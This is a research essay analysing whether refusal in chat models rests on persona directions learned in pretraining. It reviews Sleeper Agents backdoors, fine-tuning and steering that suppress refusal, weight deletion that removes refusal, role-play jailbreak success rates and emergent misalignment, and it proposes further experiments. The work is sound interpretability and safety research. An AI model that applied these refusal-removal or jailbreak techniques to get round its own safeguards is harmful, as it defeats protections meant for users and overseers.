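Behaviour learned late can be very durable. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models after pretraining to behave harmfully only in response to a trigger, and reported that this behaviour survived later safety training. The trigger probably helps explain this, because safety training on data that never include the trigger puts little pressure on the model to change its response to it. This kind of durability depends on whether later training covers the situations in which the behaviour appears, so a behaviour learned in pretraining could survive in the same way.

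Some effects of pretraining fade quickly. In *Alignment Pretraining*, base models pretrained on text about well-behaved AI systems scored lower on questionnaires for psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a manipulative, self-serving character), but post-training removed most of the personality differences between the models. Under the depth premise, these traits should have lasted because they came from pretraining. The same models' advantage on the scenario questions survived post-training much better.

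A trait can also disappear from behaviour while its representation remains, as happened with the toxic neurons in GPT-2. The questionnaires measured only behaviour, so the old personality differences may still be represented in the post-trained models. If so, that would support the claim that representations last, but it would not show that pretraining still controls how those models behave.

### What the fine-tuning targets

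Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning could stop models refusing while barely changing their internal representation of harmfulness. This is perhaps the most tempting evidence that early representations last longer. If that representation comes from pretraining and refusal comes from post-training, fine-tuning removed the newer behaviour and left the older representation largely intact.

But the training examples paired harmful requests with compliant answers, so the model could fit them by changing only its answers, not how it judged the requests. In the toy network with r = max(0, h − 2), raising the threshold from 2 to 5 would stop the refusal of a request with *h* = 5 without changing *h*. The model's harmfulness judgement could therefore have survived even if the model had learned it just before this training.

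Lowering *h* from 5 to 2 would also have stopped the refusal, but training mostly didn't do this, which is some evidence that the harmfulness representation is harder to change. The reason might be that the model uses it for several purposes, or that the fine-tuning was so brief that it changed only the part of the mechanism that was easiest to change. Either could be true of a representation learned late, although pretraining gives a representation more time to acquire many uses.

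One could separate origin from targeting by training a second copy of the same model on the same requests, with the same number of examples and learning rate, to say that the requests are harmless while still refusing them. If this copy's internal harmfulness judgement changed as easily as refusal did in the first copy, Zhao and colleagues' result would mainly reflect what their fine-tuning targeted. If the copy learned to give the false answers but its internal judgement stayed the same, the harmfulness representation would seem durable even when fine-tuning targets judgements of harmfulness. Showing that it is durable because it came from pretraining would still require a model that learned the same distinction later.

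## Whether refusal rests on a good-versus-bad persona axis

Even if persona directions outlasted refusal under identical further training, refusal might not depend on them. A small model with three internal quantities shows why. Harm recognition *h* is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. Persona *p* is +1 for a good character and −1 for a bad one, and *r* is the refusal signal. Pretraining built *h* and *p*, and post-training built *r*. Post-training could have connected them in at least three ways:

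- Nested: r = h(1 + p)/2, and the model refuses if *r* exceeds 0.5.
- Parallel: r = h, and the model refuses if *r* exceeds 0.5.
- Gated: r = h, and the model refuses only if *r* exceeds 0.5 and *p* is positive.

The table shows what happens to a harmful request when an experimenter flips *p* to −1 and then also raises *r* by 1.

| Structure | p = +1 | p = −1 | p = −1, r raised by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
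| Nested | r = 1, refuses | r = 0, complies | r = 1, refuses |
| Parallel | r = 1, refuses | r = 1, refuses | r = 2, refuses |
| Gated | r = 1, refuses | r = 1, complies | r = 2, complies |

Refusal stops and then returns in the nested structure, never stops in the parallel one, and stops without returning in the gated one. All three structures have the same history, so we can't distinguish them by when each quantity arose.

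The usual experiments on the refusal direction can't distinguish the three structures either. As long as *p* stays at +1, setting *r* to zero stops all three from refusing a harmful request, and raising *r* by 1 makes all three refuse a harmless one. Arditi and colleagues found both effects in chat models, but both would appear whether or not refusal depends on persona.

Real models may mix these structures or have additional routes. For example, *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) found that in a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the activations and the written chain of thought each carry part of the refusal signal.

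### Steering with a compliant persona

Zhong and Li came closest to flipping *p* in a real model. In the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, they extracted a persona vector for the trait "compliant" and added it at layer 20 while the models answered 313 harmful requests. In some runs they also added the refusal direction, or removed the component of the activations along the persona vector.

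A response counted as a refusal if it contained a standard refusal phrase near the start. Any other response counted as harmful if at least one of two classifiers flagged it, and as degenerate if neither did.

| Intervention | Llama: refused | Llama: harmful | Llama: degenerate | Qwen: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% | 69.0% |
| Compliant vector added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 42.2% | 56.2% | 31.9% |
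| The same, refusal direction added at layer 14 | 2.6% | 95.8% | 1.6% | 23.0% |
| The same, refusal direction added at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5% | 24.6% | 9.9% | 70.0% |
| The same, persona component removed at layer 18 | 1.9% | 46.0% | 52.1% | 28.1% |
| The same, persona component removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 67.1% |
| The same, persona component removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 10.2% | 3.8% | 75.7% |
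| The same, persona component removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 18.8% | 31.3% | 38.3% |
| The same, random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 44.4% | 54.0% | 32.3% |

(In the last seven rows, "the same" means that the compliant vector is still added at layer 20.)

Zhong and Li conclude that persona gates refusal in the late layers, meaning that the network still computes a refusal signal but a compliant persona stops it from affecting the answer. Adding the refusal direction early, at layer 14, did not restore refusals, as expected if a later gate blocks the signal. Adding it late brought Llama's refusal rate back to 65.5%, which also fits this account if the signal entered after the gate.

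The late return fits the nested structure just as well, because in that structure the persona lowers *r* and the experimenter raises it again. It is also unclear why the return in Llama was only partial. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) points out that successful steering with one added vector doesn't show that a single direction reliably controls the behaviour. The missing refusals may depend on part of the signal that the added direction lacks.

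### Adding a vector and removing it again

Zhong and Li consider the removal of the persona component their strongest evidence. At layer 20, though, the removal follows directly after the addition. Let *x* be the activation there, *u* the unit vector along the persona direction, and *c* the length of the added vector. Then

(x + c·u) − [(x + c·u)·u] u = x − (x·u) u.

Removing the component at layer 20 cancels the added length *c*, whatever its size. This undoes the steering completely, so the return of refusal to 96.8% doesn't show that persona mediates refusal in the unsteered model.

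The right-hand side of the equation is equivalent to ablating the persona component from an unsteered model, so it can also show whether Llama needs its natural compliant component at layer 20 to refuse as usual. Apparently it doesn't, since refusal was 96.8% without the component and 97.4% with it. In Qwen the rates were 67.1% and 69.0%. This doesn't prove that refusal is independent of the component, because later layers could write the component back. But if there is a gate at this layer, it is open when the compliant component is zero and closes only when steering makes the component large.

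The results at the other layers are also less informative than they seem. Removal at layer 18 could not have undone the addition, which happens later, at layer 20. Removal at layers 22 and 24 restored progressively fewer refusals in Llama, probably because the layers in between had already responded to the added vector. We would expect the same pattern wherever the vector was added, so it doesn't locate a gate. Removing a random direction could hardly have restored refusal either, because it leaves nearly all of the added vector in place.

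Zhong and Li also conclude that persona takes effect after the network computes refusal. Their design made any other finding unlikely, because a vector added at layer 20 can affect earlier layers only through text the model has already written. Orgad and colleagues removed refusal from the same Llama model by deleting weights only in layers 11 to 15, so Zhong and Li probably added the persona vector after most of the relevant computation. If persona normally contributes to the refusal signal at layer 10, Zhong and Li would have missed it.

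Adding the refusal direction early failed, but this would be stronger evidence for a gate if the resulting text had been normal. With the direction added at layer 14, one classifier flagged 98.1% of Llama's responses as unsafe. Yet a separate judge gave them an average of only 0.01 on a 0-to-3 scale for useful harmful information, compared with 0.61 for persona steering alone, so the responses cannot have been ordinary compliance.

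Adding the refusal direction early also reduced refusal. Llama refused 85.9% of the requests when Zhong and Li removed the persona component at layer 22, but only 31.9% when they also added the refusal direction at layer 14. They acknowledge that the early addition may cause a separate failure, and they don't use this result to support their main claim.

Another experiment on Llama 3.1 8B makes such a failure plausible. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) compared refusal directions estimated from the residual stream with directions estimated from the attention output, before the network adds it to the stream. Steering with the attention-output direction protected the model against jailbreaks, but steering with the residual-stream direction made its text degenerate. Zhong and Li also used residual-stream directions. However, Arditi and colleagues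 used such directions to cause ordinary refusals in many models, so the problem may depend on the layer and the steering strength.

### What the compliant vector represents

The good-versus-bad axis concerns whether a character has good intentions, but a compliant character can have good or bad ones. Zhong and Li extracted vectors for evil, nurturing, and six other traits, and showed that the evil and nurturing vectors change how hostile or caring the models sound. They used only the compliant vector in the refusal experiments, so their results don't show whether an evil persona weakens refusal.

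The compliant vector is also close to refusal because of how it was built. Zhong and Li compared the model's activations at the last token before the answer under two sets of system prompts. The positive prompts told the model to share complete information without warnings. Several of the negative ones told it to refuse, including one that read, "Never give a direct answer. Always deflect, redirect, or refuse." A vector that separates these two conditions should contain much of the difference between a model about to answer and one about to refuse. Its suppression of refusal is therefore weaker evidence about persona than it would be if the prompts had never mentioned refusal.

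The drop in Llama's refusals also overstates how willing the model became to help with harm, since 56.2% of the steered responses were labeled degenerate. It is unclear what those responses were, because the label would also cover a harmless answer that avoids the request, and 25.9% of unsteered Qwen's responses received it too. Steered answers to 50 harmless questions all remained coherent, so the steering did not simply break the models.

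At layer 20, the cosine similarity between the compliant vector and the refusal direction was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. Zhong and Li argue that the two directions are too far from opposite for persona steering to work by cancelling the refusal signal directly. But cancellation depends on the length of the steering vector as well as the cosine. Adding a vector of length 10 along the compliant direction lowers the component along the refusal direction by 1.8 in Llama and 2.8 in Qwen. If the refusal component of a typical harmful request is about that large, steering cancels it.

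One could test this by subtracting from the compliant vector its component along the refusal direction and steering with what remains. The remainder would keep

√(1 − 0.18²) ≈ 98%

of the original length in Llama, and 96% in Qwen. If it suppressed refusal about as well as the full vector, direct cancellation could not be the main explanation.

A low cosine doesn't show that two directions work through separate mechanisms either. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) derived refusal vectors using a difference in means and two kinds of training, and the cosines between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42. For each vector, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connections between parts of the network, that carried at least 85% of its steering effect.

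In Gemma 2 2B, a circuit containing about a tenth of the connections carried most of one vector's effect. The same circuit also carried most of the effect of the other vectors, while random circuits twice its size carried less than 10%. Persona and refusal vectors could likewise look geometrically distinct and still affect the answer through the same connections.

### Two meanings of "downstream"

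The title of Zhong and Li's paper, *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, means that persona affects whether the model refuses. In the discussion, they place the persona gate downstream of the refusal signal, meaning that the gate acts in later layers. Both can be true because a gate that acts after the signal can still affect whether the model refuses.

Neither statement concerns the order of training, since both models had already gone through chat training. If the gated account is right, it also doesn't fit well with the idea that refusal rests on an older persona axis. The network would compute the refusal signal without using persona, and persona would only determine later whether that signal affects the answer.

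### The assistant axis

Refusal might depend on another persona axis, the assistant axis, which Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (*The Assistant Axis*, 2026) found in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer the same questions in its default manner and in 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and pirate. The axis is the mean activation for default answers minus the mean over the roles the model fully adopted. It closely matches the main way the roles differ from one another.

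The axis probably originates partly in pretraining. When Lu and colleagues steered two base models along the axis taken from their chat versions, the models more often described themselves as having supportive jobs, such as therapist or consultant. They also ran the base version of Gemma on the chat version's role-played answers, and the main axes of variation were nearly identical in both models. They think the assistant axis mainly comes from helpful human characters in the base model, and that post-training links it to being an AI.

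The Assistant axis isn't a good-versus-bad axis. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Moving away from the Assistant seems to make harmful characters possible without favoring them over harmless ones. The vector from angel to demon would be a more natural candidate for a good-versus-bad axis.

Lu and colleagues tested the assistant axis on jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character likely to comply. These prompts produced harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without them. Steering towards the Assistant greatly reduced harmful answers but increased refusals only slightly, and only in some models. The models mostly still engaged with the question but answered harmlessly. For example, Llama, playing a violent eco-extremist, recommended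 boycotts instead of sabotage.

If refusal depended strongly on this axis, in either the nested or the gated way, restoring the Assistant should have restored many refusals. Instead, the axis seems to affect harmfulness mainly by changing what the model writes when it doesn't refuse. The test is imperfect because some of the questions have harmless answers, and the ordinary Assistant might not refuse them either. Even so, it provides an example of a persona direction that probably arose in pretraining and has a large effect on harmful answers but little effect on refusal.

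Zhong and Li extracted an assistant axis for their two smaller models and found that its cosine with the refusal direction was −0.12 in Llama and −0.06 in Qwen, which also suggests little connection between the two. Cheng and colleagues' result means these low cosines can't rule out a connection, so the steering experiments are better evidence.

### Refusing and answering harmfully depend on different weights

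If a single good-to-bad axis controlled everything from refusal to malicious advice, damaging it should affect all these behaviours. Orgad and colleagues deleted weights selected for one behaviour and measured the effect on others. The harmfulness scores in the table run from 0 to 1. In the first two rows, the experimenters gave the answer a harmful opening to get past refusal.

| Deleted weights | Llama 3.1 8B: harmfulness | Llama 3.1 8B: refusal rate | Qwen2.5 14B: harmfulness | Qwen2.5 14B: refusal rate |
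|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 85% | 0.17 | 100% |
| Those for harmful answers | 0.04 | 99% | 0.00 | 100% |
| Those for refusal | 0.73 | 6% | 0.78 | 4% |

Researchers call this pattern a double dissociation because either ability can be impaired while the other keeps working. The sets of weights for different abilities also barely overlapped. This low overlap is weaker evidence than the behaviour, because the older method for removing refusal deletes far more weights than the newer one, and sets of such different sizes can't score high on the overlap measure used.

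The weights that Orgad and colleagues deleted seem to support the ability to write harmful answers, not the inclination to do so. The table alone could also fit a single axis, because deleting these weights might have moved the model towards the good end, which would explain why Llama refused more. But when the researchers also prevented refusal, the damaged models often answered harmful requests with repetitive or incoherent text. A model with a better character would more likely have redirected the user, as the models of Lu and colleagues did under steering.

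Orgad and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment. Before fine-tuning chat models on bad medical, sports or financial advice, they deleted weights that had contributed to such advice in a fine-tuned copy. This reduced emergent misalignment in every model and domain, although the models still learned to give the bad advice. Deleting the weights for harmful answers to harmful requests reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, and by much less.

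A strong single-axis account predicts that helping with a harmful request and volunteering malicious advice will depend on the same critical parts of the model. These results count against that prediction, but they don't rule out a shared direction, because both behaviours could depend on the same direction through different weights. Suppose *p* is the activation along that direction, and helping with harm depends on *w₁p* while malicious advice depends on *w₂p*. Deleting *w₁* would stop only the first behaviour, although both use *p*. To rule out a shared direction, researchers would need to ablate the direction itself and measure both behaviours.

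The deletion experiments give some evidence that refusal and the ability to explain harm share some mechanisms. When Orgad and colleagues removed refusal from Qwen2.5 14B with the more aggressive method, the score for its explanations of why requests are harmful fell from 5.0 to 2.4 on a five-point scale. In response to a question about what was wrong with pirating software, for example, it generated an objection that "pirate software" might mean software for pirate-themed games. Their gentler method lowered the score to 3.7. Part of this loss may be general damage to the model.

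It is less clear whether refusal depends on recognising harm. After the researchers deleted weights for harm detection, Qwen no longer answered "yes" when asked whether harmful requests were harmful, yet it still refused 81% of such requests. The deletion may have affected only its answers to yes-or-no questions, leaving an internal representation of harm that refusal could use. The researchers found no way to remove harm detection from Llama without damaging its general abilities.

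### What evidence about origin can show

Finding a direction early in training can show that refusal training didn't create it. For example, Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted an evil vector early in Olmo 3's pretraining, so refusal training can't have produced that vector. The argument applies only to the early vector, because the evil vector at the end of pretraining pointed in a mostly different direction.

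Evidence about origin can also shift the odds between explanations, usually by a small amount. Suppose that one initially considers the nested and parallel structures equally likely. Suppose also that one would expect to find an early persona direction in 90% of models with the nested structure and in 80% of those with the parallel one. Finding it multiplies the odds by

0.90 / 0.80 = 1.125,

which raises the probability of the nested structure from 50% to about 53%. Now suppose that flipping persona would stop refusal in 90% of nested models and 5% of parallel ones. Observing this multiplies the odds by 18 and, starting from 50%, raises the probability to about 95%. These numbers are invented, but the difference is realistic, because pretraining produces persona directions whether or not refusal later uses them.

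It would be more informative to find the opposite order, where a model refuses reliably before any persona direction is detectable, because its refusal could then hardly have started as a computation on persona. Showing this would require a sensitive test for persona, since the standard method fails on checkpoints that can't yet write coherently.

Knowing when a direction arose can also help researchers choose an intervention. An evil vector extracted before the model trains on instruction data can't contain a refusal signal learned from that data, so it avoids part of the problem with the compliant vector. Comparing checkpoints can also show where to look for new connections. In Olmo 3, the evil vector's steering effect fell mainly at DPO, so it would be worth testing the vector's effect on refusal immediately before and after that stage.

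The date of a direction doesn't show whether refusal depends on it, as the parallel structure makes clear. It doesn't show how strongly refusal depends on it either. Consider

r = h − k(1 − p)/2,

with refusal above 0.5. For a harmful request and a bad character, *r* is 1 − k. If *k* is 0.1, then *r* is 0.9 and the model still refuses, but if *k* is 0.9, then *r* is 0.1 and it complies. The same two old quantities and the same late connection can thus make persona nearly irrelevant to refusal or almost decisive.

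It also doesn't show whether refusal depends on the persona direction or the reverse. An older direction can receive new inputs late in training. For example, post-training might teach a model to treat an answer that begins with a refusal as coming from a conscientious character. The refusal signal would then increase the older persona component, and changing the persona might have no effect on refusal. A correlation between the two in the finished model would look the same in either case.

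### Interventions that could settle the question

The most direct test would steer the finished Olmo 3 chat model with an evil vector from before midtraining, added well below the layers where the refusal signal forms. The test would record the refusal signal and the model's answers to a fixed set of harmful requests. If the structure is nested, the signal should fall and refusals should stop. If it is gated, refusals should stop while the signal stays high. If it is parallel, neither should change.

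If refusals stopped, the experimenters would reset the refusal signal to its unsteered value for the same request. This is better than adding a large multiple of the refusal direction, which can make the output incoherent. If refusals then returned, that would support the nested structure, provided the restored signal enters before any later gate. The fraction that returned would estimate the mediated share, subject to the cautions about interaction and incomplete directions that apply to any mediation test.

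Besides random vectors of the same length at the same layer, it would help to use as a control an evil vector with its component along the refusal direction removed. Steering can show that an extreme persona is able to stop refusal, but not whether ordinary refusal needs the persona component. To test that, experimenters should also ablate the component from the unsteered model, at several layers at once so that later layers can't easily restore it.

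A method like that of Cheng and colleagues could trace how the persona vector affects refusal. Researchers would steer with the vector while holding chosen connections at their unsteered values, to find which connections the effect requires. If these were largely the connections that carry refusal steering, the persona and refusal directions would share a mechanism despite their low cosine similarity. Repeating the steering at several strengths would show how strongly refusal responds, and whether it weakens gradually or fails suddenly, as a gate might.

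If refusal rests on a single good-versus-bad axis, the same vector should also change other behaviours, such as dishonesty and malicious advice on innocent questions, at similar strengths. If different bad traits needed different vectors, refusal could still depend on one of them, but not on a general axis.

The reverse experiment would ablate the refusal direction and ask the model innocent questions, such as what it would do with great power. If refusal were suppressing a malicious persona, some of the answers should become malicious. If the answers stayed kind and the model only started answering harmful requests, then refusal was not suppressing such a persona.
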